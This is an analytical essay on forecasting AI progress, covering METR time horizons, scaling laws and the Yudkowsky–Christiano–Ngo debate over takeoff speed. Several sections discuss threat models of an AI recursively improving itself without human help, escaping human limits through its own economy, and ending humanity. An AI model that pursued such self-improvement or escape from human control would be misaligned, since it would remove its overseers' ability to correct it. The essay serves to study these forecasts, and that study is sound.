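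To predict whether a model will answer a multiple-choice question correctly, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities it will give to the wrong options as well as the correct one. A larger model may raise its probability for the correct option from 10% to 20% and still fail the question because its probability for one wrong option has risen from 5% to 30%.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) tested how often forecasts of this kind work by re-examining 46 tasks from an earlier study. Only 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly, as a simple formula would predict. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. On one test of common sense, scores followed a smooth trend in one laboratory's experiments but rose and fell in another's.

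*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports better results from replacing the fixed formula with a neural network that learns from the score histories of many models and predicts how a new history will continue. Across 66 tasks, the network's predictions were off by about 2 percentage points on average, against 3.6 for a standard S-shaped curve, and it also worked on tasks and model families it had not seen. This favours Christiano's side more than the 39% figure does. But the method needs an existing score history, and Gwern had asked about abilities that don't have one yet.

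### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a measure closer to what people care about than perplexity. It expresses an AI's ability as the length of task it can complete, in the working time of a skilled person. METR describes the procedure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then has each AI attempt each task six times and fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

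chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and b sets how quickly the AI's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. An AI can reach higher reliability only on much shorter tasks. If b is 1, an AI with a 50% horizon of an hour has an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes how large this gap is in METR's results.

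METR then plots each leading model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means a constant doubling time. In 2025 it reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the analysis with 228 tasks instead of 170 and reported a different doubling time for each starting date. The last column of this table shows where each rate would put the horizon after a year, starting from the 320 minutes of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025.

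| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Horizon a year after Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 93 hours |

Three people could each fit a straight line to METR's data and get forecasts for the following year that differ almost fivefold. The trend also depends on the choice of tasks. With the new set, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made progress look faster.

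An hour of human time may not be a constant unit of difficulty either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The horizon rose from about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so part of the rapid growth since 2023 may come from this easy stretch. The easy stretch can't explain all of the growth, because the horizon still doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, released nine months later.

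By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks that the models failed. It needs many such tasks to find the length at which an AI fails half the time. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the times for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls the set "nearly saturated". In May, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

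The measurements were imprecise well below that ceiling. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post, only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, where most of 2025's progress took place. Another post, *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, points out that the error ranges for GPT-4 and the obviously better Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap. These problems don't undermine the trend over several years, but they may make estimates of progress over a few months unreliable.

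### Which lines held

METR's trend of time horizons doubling every seven months was too slow almost as soon as METR published it. Extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the trend gives a horizon of about 2 hours 40 minutes for Opus 4.5. METR measured 5 hours 20 minutes, with an error range from just under 3 hours to about 12. From that measurement, horizons would have reached 16 hours around October 2026 at the seven-month doubling rate, or in mid-April at the 89-day rate.

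In May 2026, METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The faster line therefore came much closer, though only over a few months and with a measurement at the edge of what the test can support. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that fixing a mistake lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. Taking the full 20% off Opus 4.5's horizon moves the two dates to early December and mid-May, which doesn't change the result.

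People who knew the data well were also too cautious. A METR employee wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the 2019–2025 trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and that their own software engineering forecasts from a month earlier already felt "much too conservative".

A broader measure shows a similar break. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data to December 2025, Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of just under 8. A forecast that kept to the earlier rate from April 2024 would have been about 17 points too low by September 2026, which is the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and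 GPT-6 Astra. Those two models came out 13 months apart, and the new rate predicts a rise of about 16 points over that time, so switching to it would have worked well.

The pace probably quickened because developers began putting far more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another LessWrong post, predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Christiano's procedure can account for such a change because it includes adjusting for inputs, but the forecaster still has to know beforehand that a new input is about to grow.

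On the whole, these results fit the gradualists' view better than Yudkowsky's picture of jumps, at least for the measures themselves. The slope did change, and a year at METR's 89-day doubling time brings about 2.2 years of progress at the older rate. Anyone who used the older rate to plan two or three years ahead would make a large error, but the change is far smaller than the sudden ten-year leaps that AI Impacts counted in other technologies.

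### What the height of the line means

Yudkowsky was still making Gwern's argument in 2025, when he and Nate Soares of MIRI published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. On the book's website, *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?* grants that extending a steady trend line for another year or two often works, but argues that it is hard to know what an AI will be able to do at a given point on the line. Nobody can say which perplexity corresponds to which strength at chess, let alone where on the graph an AI becomes able to kill everyone, so developers have to run the system to find out.

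METR's time horizon partly meets this objection, because a day's work means more to people than 0.80 bits per character. But a model's horizon doesn't predict which tasks of around that length it will complete. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

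METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), by one of the original study's main authors, warns that many people overstate how precise the measurements are and draw conclusions the evidence doesn't support. The tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a computer, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. METR found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and it expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

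The link from ability to effect is even less certain. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the software business, extends METR's trend to the point where AI can do tasks that take a person a working year (2,000 hours). That is about eight and a half doublings from Opus 4.5, which would come at the end of 2027 if task length doubles every 89 days and in the middle of 2030 if it doubles every 196 days. The paper uses the trend to date the ability, but cautions that even if later benchmark results fit the trend well, they cannot show when customers will stop buying software and have AI write it instead.

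## How Yudkowsky reasons from a model of intelligence

Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could predict an AI's abilities from a graph, so he reasoned from a theory of intelligence. He claimed that general problem-solving has a core, and that a mind with this core can work in many fields it has never practised. He also claimed that self-reinforcing improvement has a threshold. Below it, each round of improvement leads to a smaller one until the process dies out, and above it the rounds keep getting bigger. An AI with the core could also do AI research, and if its improvements crossed the threshold, it would rapidly become far more capable, a process he called "FOOM".

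A person can accept either claim and reject the other. AI might become very general and still improve slowly, because experiments take time or each improvement is harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky asked readers of his first conversation with Ngo not to call any one argument his main idea, since he chose his arguments according to what the other person found hard to believe.

### A core that carries over

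Our ancestors' brains evolved for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting one another, but people later used much the same brains to build nuclear reactors and spaceships. Yudkowsky liked to point out that people have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars. He concluded that natural selection had produced something that works on problems in general.

Yudkowsky thought abilities were harder to separate than most people expect. A system trained to drive red cars, for example, will be very close to driving blue ones, because the two problems have so much in common. He suspected that proving theorems and manipulating people are similarly connected, because both require some of the same methods of reasoning. If so, someone who doesn't know those methods will overestimate how good an AI can get at science without also getting good at more dangerous things.

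Yudkowsky cited the difference between chimpanzees and humans as evidence that the core can arrive suddenly. Natural selection works by adding genes, and it added rather few between our chimp-like ancestors and us, yet humans became capable in a huge number of fields at once. So there must be some fairly small change that turns a mind suited to a chimpanzee's life into one that can do nuclear physics. The argument is good evidence that such a change exists, but weaker evidence that AI developers will come across it in the same way, because they start from different designs and search by different methods.

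Yudkowsky agreed with Christiano that the curve should look at least somewhat different when designers aim for usefulness, which evolution never did. He objected that Christiano had inferred from this difference that the curve would be smooth, without working out its actual shape. The objection is fair, but it leaves the shape unknown, and the curve could still be smooth.

Language models were a further complication. Yudkowsky described GPT-3 as an enormous collection of memorised shallow patterns, which let it cover many fields without having the core. He said this was another route into some fields and didn't make the core less real. But if AI can become broadly useful by that route first, knowing that a core exists doesn't help much in predicting the years before AI acquires it.

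Ngo had once found the comparison with chimpanzees fairly compelling, but Ngo and Yudkowsky record a later conversation in which he said the details had made it less so. He thought that part of the human jump came from a sharp shift in culture, which wouldn't happen again when people train AI. Yudkowsky replied that AI has its own advantages, since a developer may be able to keep adding computers to an AI, while nobody can enlarge a human brain or merge several into one. He also suggested that complicated systems often contain thresholds, and that people imagine one smooth curve only when they don't know the details.

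Ngo then argued that we should expect few thresholds in AI's effect on the world. He thought people would do whatever an AI couldn't, so it could be useful before it had every skill. Early humans had no smarter species to help them in this way. Yudkowsky accepted something like this for the period before general AI, and it was one reason he expected early AI to add only marginal new products to industries that would still be mostly human. Ngo's argument is strong for that period, but it stops applying once an AI no longer needs people's help.

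The human case may also limit how sharp the threshold can be. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who joined Christiano and colleagues in commenting on the logs, noted that the human genome seems to have stopped right at the threshold. If a tiny genetic change could carry a species far past it, it would be odd to find one there. He granted that Yudkowsky was uncertain about the threshold's shape and had no reason to rule out a very sharp one.

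### The return on cognitive investment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to put this sort of evidence into economic terms. He asked how much thinking ability an AI gets in return for using what it has to make bigger, faster or better-designed minds.

The return might be very poor. In what the paper calls an "intelligence fizzle", performance grows only as the logarithm of the work put in. If an AI does 1,000 units of work on itself, it gains ln(1,000), or about 6.908 units. If it adds those to its effort and tries again, it gains ln(1,006.908), or about 6.915. A third try also gives about 6.915, so reinvesting achieves almost nothing. Chess provides some evidence for such returns, because computing power must grow exponentially for a program's rating to rise steadily. But better methods had also been improving chess programs, and had recently advanced much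 faster than the hardware.

If the return is slightly better than break-even, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has similarly grown roughly exponentially for decades as people reinvested what they learned and earned. In this scenario, which Yudkowsky attributed to Hanson, AI would gradually speed up the whole economy until it doubled every month to a year, and no single AI would matter much. If the return is large and quick, the result is an "intelligence explosion", in which one system rewrites its own software or takes over more computers, and uses each gain to get the next.

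Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue against the fizzle. If each further step in intelligence took ten times as much evolution as the one before, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it didn't. The return therefore can't diminish as fast as the fizzle requires, at least over the stretch that evolution covered. In a footnote, Yudkowsky called this version "incredibly oversimplified" and referred readers to a longer one.

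The growth of the brain gives another, less direct bound. A bigger brain needs more food, so natural selection favours it only if the benefit of the extra tissue outweighs that need. When he announced the paper, Yudkowsky wrote that the growth of hominid brains is evidence that the benefit of extra tissue was rising, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved. This growth doesn't directly measure how much cleverer a mind becomes when its brain doubles in size, because a simple plot of brain volume against achievement would mix up the effects of size and wiring.

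Yudkowsky also pointed out that people had developed farming, science and computing without being able to use those gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself, so he expected its abilities to grow much faster than humanity's had. This is a good reason to expect faster growth, but it isn't enough to estimate how much faster.

These bounds all come from evolution or human history, but the forecast is about engineering. A step that took natural selection a million years might take a programmer an afternoon, or the other way round. The paper treats the relation between the two as a separate question, and the whole subject as an open problem. Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its curve and state which curves it thought past observations had ruled out. That would make the disagreement much more precise, although a theory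 adjusted to fit the past can still fail on the next case.

### The chain reaction

The paper introduces the threshold with the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. The reaction grows by itself if k is above 1 and dies out if k is below 1, unless something keeps supplying neutrons.

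Fermi had calculated that the pile would pass this point between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium bricks. The team suppressed the reaction with neutron-absorbing rods and then pulled one out six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron count rose and levelled off. Someone extending that pattern would have expected the count to level off again. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reactor down 28 minutes later.

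A small change in k can make a large difference. If a chain reaction starts with one neutron, generation n contains kⁿ neutrons on average. If k is below 1, the average total over all generations is 1/(1 − k), which is 1,000 when k is 0.999.

| k | Neutrons in generation 1,000 | Neutrons in generation 10,000 | Total by generation 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.37 | 0.00005 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10,000 |
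| 1.001 | 2.7 | 22,000 | 22 million |

Christiano claimed that an AI mediocre at self-improvement will come before one that is great at it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said it might come only a month or an hour earlier. He compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, where k is the average number of neutrons each neutron goes on to produce. Raising k by 0.2% can turn a reaction that stops at about 1,000 neutrons into one that has produced 22 million and is still growing. Yudkowsky and Christiano were arguing about whether gradual changes in design lead to gradual changes in results, and one clear counterexample is enough to show that they need not.

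Nobody has measured a k for AI, so the example doesn't show that AI research is near such a threshold. Yudkowsky wrote in the 2013 paper that he intended no argument by analogy. Fermi's k also stayed about the same while the neutrons multiplied, whereas an AI that has made the easy improvements to itself may find the next ones harder. Its growth would stop if its k fell from 1.001 to 0.999.

The threshold may already have been crossed. Researchers already use computers to design better computers, and if the combustion view is right, the economy as a whole has had a k slightly above 1 for a long time. The threshold would then matter only for an AI improving itself without human help. Christiano expected AI to speed up the whole field well before any AI could do that, so progress would already be fast when one could.

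Growth can also be slow after crossing the threshold. In Fermi's reactor k was 1.0006, but about 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the further decay of split atoms. Without these, k would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second.

The doubling takes about 1,155 generations in both cases, since 1.0006 to the power of 1,155 is about 2. But the average generation lasted about a tenth of a second in Fermi's reactor and would have lasted less than a ten-thousandth of a second in the faster one. For AI, a generation might be as long as it takes to edit some code, train a new model or build a chip factory. These times differ by far more than the generation times of the two reactors. Yudkowsky's explosion scenario assumes that an AI can improve a great deal through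 the quick changes before it needs any of the slow ones.

Fermi understood uranium and neutrons well enough to predict which pull of the control rod would make the chain reaction self-sustaining. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody understands minds that well, so he hoped to learn only whether a self-improving AI could pass the threshold at all. That would be worth knowing, but it would be much less informative than a forecast.

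### Perpetual motion and Ngo's question

In September 2021 Ngo asked Yudkowsky what his theory had successfully predicted. They were discussing expected utility, which is a theory of how minds make choices, not of takeoff. An agent that follows it gives each possible outcome a value, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. Yudkowsky thought that any AI capable of solving many new problems would end up planning in roughly this way, and he based some of his most pessimistic forecasts on that.

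Ngo said it would be very strange if a theory that made so many predictions about things nobody can check yet made none about things people can check now. Yudkowsky answered that it made plenty, but people found them too obvious to count. For example, it predicts that people will want some things more than others, and that if a regulation stops somebody making money in one way, they will look for another. He compared this with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people will enjoy sex. Everyone knew that already, but it is still evidence for the theory, because without evolution there would be no reason for animals to enjoy reproducing more than rolling down hills.

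Ngo agreed that fitting known facts gives a theory some support, but he worried that people easily persuade themselves that an elegant theory fits what they have already seen. He thought advance predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this. Yudkowsky said that there are only two major cases of general intelligence to learn from, natural selection and humans, and that both had already happened. He added that people who refuse to theorise from them will use some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought that having only two cases made the lack of successful predictions about them a more serious problem.

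Yudkowsky claimed less confidence in his argument than he would have in ruling out a perpetual motion machine. If this were thermodynamics, he said, he would simply tell people that nobody can build such a machine, and the debate would be over. Since it wasn't, he talked about how things looked and stayed alert for a "miracle", meaning a welcome surprise that his model didn't predict. He compared himself to a person lost in a forest who guesses which way is north and walks that way, but with less confidence than somebody with a map.

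Scientists came to trust thermodynamics in the way Ngo was asking for. Water expands as it freezes, so freezing water can lift a weight. In 1849 the engineer James Thomson realised that if water froze at the same temperature under a heavy load, people could get unlimited work from it for nothing. He concluded that pressure must lower the freezing point and calculated by how much. His brother William, later Lord Kelvin, measured the effect the following year. Scientists could therefore test the rule that perpetual motion is impossible on ordinary ice, without having to build a perpetual motion machine.

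Expected utility also has some independent support. Mathematicians have proved that agents who break its rules can be led into choices that are sure to lose them money, and engineers use it to build systems that learn from rewards. One reader offered Ngo an advance prediction, that bacteria will rarely waste energy by turning one nutrient into another and back. Ngo welcomed it as the kind of example he had wanted. But even if biologists confirmed it in every species they tested, that would show that evolved creatures use resources efficiently, which has little bearing on how fast an AI could improve itself.

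The evidence for a core of generality comes mainly from one case, humans, plus whatever support people find in recent AI. The idea of a threshold has solid mathematics behind it, but nobody had seen a mind cross one by redesigning itself. So the parts of Yudkowsky's model that matter most for takeoff have the least independent confirmation, and they can't rule out a slow takeoff the way thermodynamics rules out a car that runs without a source of energy.

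People can also use the perpetual motion comparison to argue against superintelligence. *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025) describes an imagined case in which the carmakers of a century ago all invest in a car that needs no fuel, and raises the possibility that the billions now going into superintelligence are the modern equivalent. It cites entropy in support. Because the comparison can be used to argue for either conclusion, it settles nothing until someone shows which physical limit applies to AI and how close AI is to it.

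Ngo later explained that he wanted predictions because they help distinguish a well-defined theory from a suggestive metaphor. Money flows and economies can be turbulent, but that doesn't mean fluid dynamics applies to them. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was holding a piece of mathematics to a standard meant for theories like Newton's gravity, when people don't expect calculus alone to predict how a planet moves. Yudkowsky said the right question is how anyone knows that the thing in the world resembles the mathematics. That is a better question than the one they started with, but it is hard to answer for his model, because people doubt that a self-improving AI resembles a runaway reaction.

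Yudkowsky also complained about unfairness. In his 2018 essay, Christiano explained at length why his theory shouldn't have to account for the human jump, and Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had demanded detailed predictions from that theory too. The question was reasonable. But Christiano's expectation of smooth progress has a record in other technologies that can be counted, if imperfectly, as AI Impacts tried to do in its survey, while Yudkowsky had no comparable set of cases to offer.

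### The same demand in 2008

Hanson had asked for much the same thing thirteen years earlier. In "Test Near, Apply Far", a post from his 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, he wrote that new theories and abstractions are far too easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar cases, where there is a lot of evidence, before relying on them for distant ones. Thermodynamics passes this test easily, and so does Fermi's theory, since his team had measured many smaller piles before building the one in Chicago.

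In a post on what he called the "weak inside view", Yudkowsky argued that past cases are a poor guide when the underlying causes have changed. He thought a forecaster should then think through the new causes and draw only rough conclusions about whatever seems clearest, without trying to produce exact numbers or dates. He had also written against "surface analogies", arguing that two things that look alike will behave alike only if the same causes operate in both. On this view, a growth curve from farming or industry needn't apply to a mind that can rewrite itself.

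This advice is sound if the forecaster has identified the right causes. Hanson's test is a way to check that, and Yudkowsky offered no equally good alternative. Their positions are closer than they sound, because a theory of causes usually has some consequences that can be checked in familiar cases. For example, if minds have a general core, AI developers shouldn't need to build a separate system for every subject.

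This was one of the points Yudkowsky and Hanson disputed in 2008. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson expected AI to need separate training in many fields, with little carrying over between them. GPT-3 learned a wide range of tasks from one kind of training, which was closer to Yudkowsky's view, and he claimed a good deal of credit for having been closer. But GPT-3 had a simpler design than he had expected such a general system to need, and he attributed its range to shallow patterns. GPT-3 is therefore clearer evidence against Hanson's view than it is for a deep core.

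Yudkowsky's claim about self-improvement predicted later progress less well. He had spent much of the debate explaining how an AI might rewrite itself, but AI then advanced rapidly because companies trained larger systems with far more computing power. In his view, he had made "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter". He told Ngo that he had concentrated on the most interesting way Hanson could be wrong and missed a more boring one.

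Ngo doubted that this excused the theory. He argued that any claim about what will matter in future assumes that nothing more important will come along, and that this assumption was false in 2008. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people should state such assumptions explicitly. Ngo then argued that another surprise on the same scale could make Yudkowsky's 2021 abstractions less important too. Yudkowsky thought another surprise before general AI was quite possible. He objected only to counting on one that happened to make things safer, which he compared to expecting to win the lottery because the first ball matched.

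Yudkowsky also said that Ngo had misread his old argument. He said he had never meant that AI would reach human level by improving itself, only that self-improvement could take it much further once it was capable enough. He called this part of the argument "unfalsified", which was true, but no AI before 2021 had been capable enough to test it.

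## Predicting an endpoint without predicting the path

Yudkowsky had little to say about the years before any AI would be capable enough to test his theory of self-improvement. He didn't think this should make him less confident about the outcome, because people often know how something will end without knowing how it will get there. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some processes have a predictable end and an unpredictable course.
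2. The development of advanced AI is one of these processes.
3. A forecaster can therefore be confident about where AI will end up while making no predictions about the next five years.

The first premise is plainly true, and the conclusion follows if the second is also true. The hard part is showing that AI resembles the familiar examples, which depends on what makes the endpoints in those examples predictable.

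### Ice cubes and chess

Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a melting ice cube in their 2025 book. Anyone can say that an ice cube in a hot drink will end up as water, even though nobody can work out where each molecule will go. Physics also gives the final temperature. Melting a 20-gram cube in 250 grams of water at 80°C takes about 6,700 joules, at about 334 joules per gram of ice. Water gives up about 4.2 joules per gram for each degree it cools, so melting the cube cools the hot water by just over six degrees. Mixing in the ice-cold meltwater then brings the drink to about 68°C, ignoring any heat lost to the glass and the air.

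This calculation doesn't involve time. Crushed ice melts much faster than a single cube, but the drink ends at the same temperature. The result does depend on the quantities. If somebody seals the same cube in a good vacuum flask with 20 grams of water at 10°C, the water can melt only about 2.5 grams of ice before it reaches freezing point. Someone who knew only that ice melts in warmer water would wrongly predict that the whole cube melts.

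Chess forecasts rely on past games instead of a physical law. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov is a highly intelligent chess player if you can't predict his moves. He imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so in any given position he would guess the same move for both, but he still expects Kasparov to win. Chess ratings quantify such expectations. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91% against them, and anyone can check this against thousands of games.

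Yudkowsky returned to chess in a parable, *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect*. An amateur explains why a professional called Mr. Assi can't be much better than he is. He says Mr. Assi may have played three times as many games, but the most important lessons come early, so that much more practice may make someone only 10% better at forking two pieces with a knight. A young woman asks if he would like to bet on beating Mr. Assi, and he declines. Her question is a good reply to people who invent reasons why nothing could be much cleverer than they are. But it works because the two men could play each other, and nobody can arrange a practice match against a superintelligence. She is also asking him to bet, which is much like what Christiano kept asking of Yudkowsky.

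The second premise therefore needs other support. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* contains too little evidence for the claim in its title. They run an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they are hardly neutral. Still, Yudkowsky has neither an equation like the one for ice nor a record of games like the one for chess.

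A better argument for forecasting only the endpoint is that the endpoint can be more likely than any one route to it. People who publish detailed scenarios say that naming the steps forces critics to identify which one they find implausible. Sceptics answer that individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field. If a scenario needs five steps, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, the whole scenario has only a 33% chance. A forecaster who predicts only the endpoint avoids this problem if most other routes also lead there, but he would have to show that they do.

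### Above the atmosphere

Early in the log of their first discussion, Yudkowsky asked Christiano for his predictions for the next ten years. Christiano said he expected AI to become gradually more useful in any given field. Yudkowsky replied that his own more confident statements were about what happens to AI "after it starts to rise out of the metaphorical atmosphere and the turbulence subsides". He was thinking of something like a rocket, which wind can push about near the ground but which follows a simple path once in space.

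He expected AI to be very strange in its early stages. Humans are also at an early stage as intelligent minds go and already do some weird things, so he expected an alien mind at a similar stage to do weird things of its own. A week later, he said there might be three months or two years with "strange half-genius systems running around", which still wouldn't be allowed to build houses. After that, in what he called the "terminal phase", he expected events to become more predictable as the AI started its own economy.

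Cotra asked why it should become so much easier in the terminal phase to know things, and to disagree with the best forecasters about them. Yudkowsky didn't really answer her. He said that bets can't settle at the very end, and that by then the forecasters might agree with him that everyone was doomed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a reason to expect forecasting to become harder instead. The speed of progress depends on how much AI contributes to research and on how much more research each further advance requires. The paper says this makes reliable forecasts very hard, particularly when AI is improving AI, which Yudkowsky expected in the terminal phase.

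Christiano asked about the approach to that phase. Even if an AI had to improve itself without help from people, why would it make almost no progress and then suddenly make very rapid progress? To Yudkowsky, this sounded like asking for a forecast of humanity's effect on global warming at the stage of *Homo erectus*, an early human that made stone tools. Human intelligence did eventually change the climate, but for most of its history there was no warming trend to measure. He claimed to know only that things take off at some sufficiently high level, as they had with humans. Christiano said he didn't understand the objection or the comparison.

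When they returned to prehistory, Christiano argued that an observer 20,000 years ago could have seen that something extraordinary was going on. Brains had been growing rapidly for millions of years, human culture had been developing for hundreds of thousands, and the changes were speeding up. Yudkowsky doubted that he himself could have foreseen the outcome without having seen the future or other planets. He also thought that people who reasoned like Christiano would have dismissed anyone who predicted moon landings. They would have pointed out that hominids could still eat only what their surroundings provided, and that their handaxes were nothing compared with a liver or a wasp's sting.

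Human evolution supports Yudkowsky's claim that important effects can appear without any earlier trend in those effects. But if he might have missed its outcome as well as the steps, then its end was hard to predict too, which makes it an awkward example for his argument that he could know the end. He did say that forecasting human evolution would have been much more of a stretch than his forecast about AI.

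### The same end in two years or twenty-three

We can be certain that something will happen and still have little idea when. Suppose a dead elm stands in a field, and nobody is going to cut it down or prop it up. It will certainly fall one day. If storms have a 3% chance of bringing it down each year, the chance that it survives n years is 0.97ⁿ, which falls to one half after about 23 years. If the trunk is rotten and the yearly chance is 30%, the chance of survival falls to one half after about two years.

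| Years from now | Chance it has fallen, at 3% a year | Chance it has fallen, at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 30% |
| 2 | 6% | 51% |
| 5 | 14% | 83% |
| 10 | 26% | 97% |
| 23 | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 95% | over 99.9% |

A farmer deciding whether it is safe to keep a tractor under a tree this winter needs to know how rotten the tree is. Being told that it will eventually fall doesn't help her decide.

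Takeoff speed is the same kind of question. Here the standing tree is AI of roughly human ability, and the fallen tree is AI far beyond it. A 3% chance each year of getting from one to the other gives a median takeoff of 23 years, and a 30% chance gives two years. A chance of about 29% each hour gives two hours. The chance wouldn't be constant in a real takeoff, but the example shows that someone can be certain AI will get there and still believe any of these speeds. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* distinguishes slow from fast takeoff by the course of progress, which is continuous and observable in a slow takeoff and so abrupt in a fast one that it outpaces outside observers.

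So the endpoint argument can't settle the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky, which was mainly about what would happen before the end.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that his model covers the last part of the path as well as the end. Nobody can predict when a toddler will knock a glass off a table 75 centimetres high, but anyone who knows how things fall can calculate that it will hit the floor about 0.4 seconds after it leaves the edge. Similarly, Yudkowsky could know very little about when AI takeoff would start and still be confident that it would be quick. He expected self-improvement to behave like a chain reaction once it started. He also thought that a critical part of the human jump had come when hominids began to increase their own food supply instead of depending on what they found on the savanna, and that an AI with its own economy would escape its limits in a similar way.

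This makes his position consistent, but he needs evidence about the fall. We can predict a fall from a table because people have measured gravity and can measure the table. Christiano didn't think AI was approaching an edge, and examples of melting ice cubes couldn't show him that it was. He also found it odd that one deep truth about the end of the world would surprise people like him, while there were no similar truths about anything else that they could check sooner. He admitted that he could see how such an "annoying situation" might come about.

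Cotra also noticed that Yudkowsky kept presenting his view as more uncertain than Christiano's, open to almost anything happening before the end. But he was more confident than Christiano that powerful AI would arrive soon, so in her opinion he was picking out a narrower range of futures, which already says something about the path.

### Two years or two hours

Cotra recalled Yudkowsky saying that AI might go from subhuman to superhuman in two hours if it was in the middle of a FOOM, or in a couple of years if the process was more like scaling up AlphaGo. Christiano expected roughly a couple of years. Cotra asked them both for probabilities across that range. Her impression was that Christiano considered two hours out of the question and two years likely, while Yudkowsky's answer to the whole range was "who knows".

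Christiano confirmed that his view of a two-hour FOOM was basically "no way". He thought it obvious that an AI that could FOOM in two hours would come after one that could FOOM in two years. Yudkowsky agreed, but doubted that the slower AI would clearly come more than two years earlier. If it does, the slower AI will have finished before the faster one exists, and the world will never see a two-hour FOOM. Christiano thought the gap would be years, and suggested that perhaps they could all agree on at least two hours.

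Christiano then described a graph of how long any given AI would take to FOOM by itself. He expected a "nice graph", and his natural guess from current progress in hardware and software was that the time would halve each year. To see why this rules out a two-hour takeoff, suppose an AI built now would need 16 years.

| Year the AI starts | Years it needs | Year it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
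| 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 6.25 |

The AIs that start in years 3 and 4 finish first, so the takeoff lasts a year or two. An AI that could finish in two hours wouldn't exist until about year 16, eleven years after the takeoff ended.

At other rates too, waiting for a better AI is worthwhile as long as the time needed for a FOOM falls by more than a day with each day of waiting. If the time needed is F years and halves every H years, it falls at a rate of F × ln 2 / H, which equals one when F = H / ln 2, or about 1.44 × H. If the time halves every year, the first FOOM to finish will have taken about 17 months. For the first one to take two hours, the time needed would have to be halving about every 83 minutes when that FOOM started.

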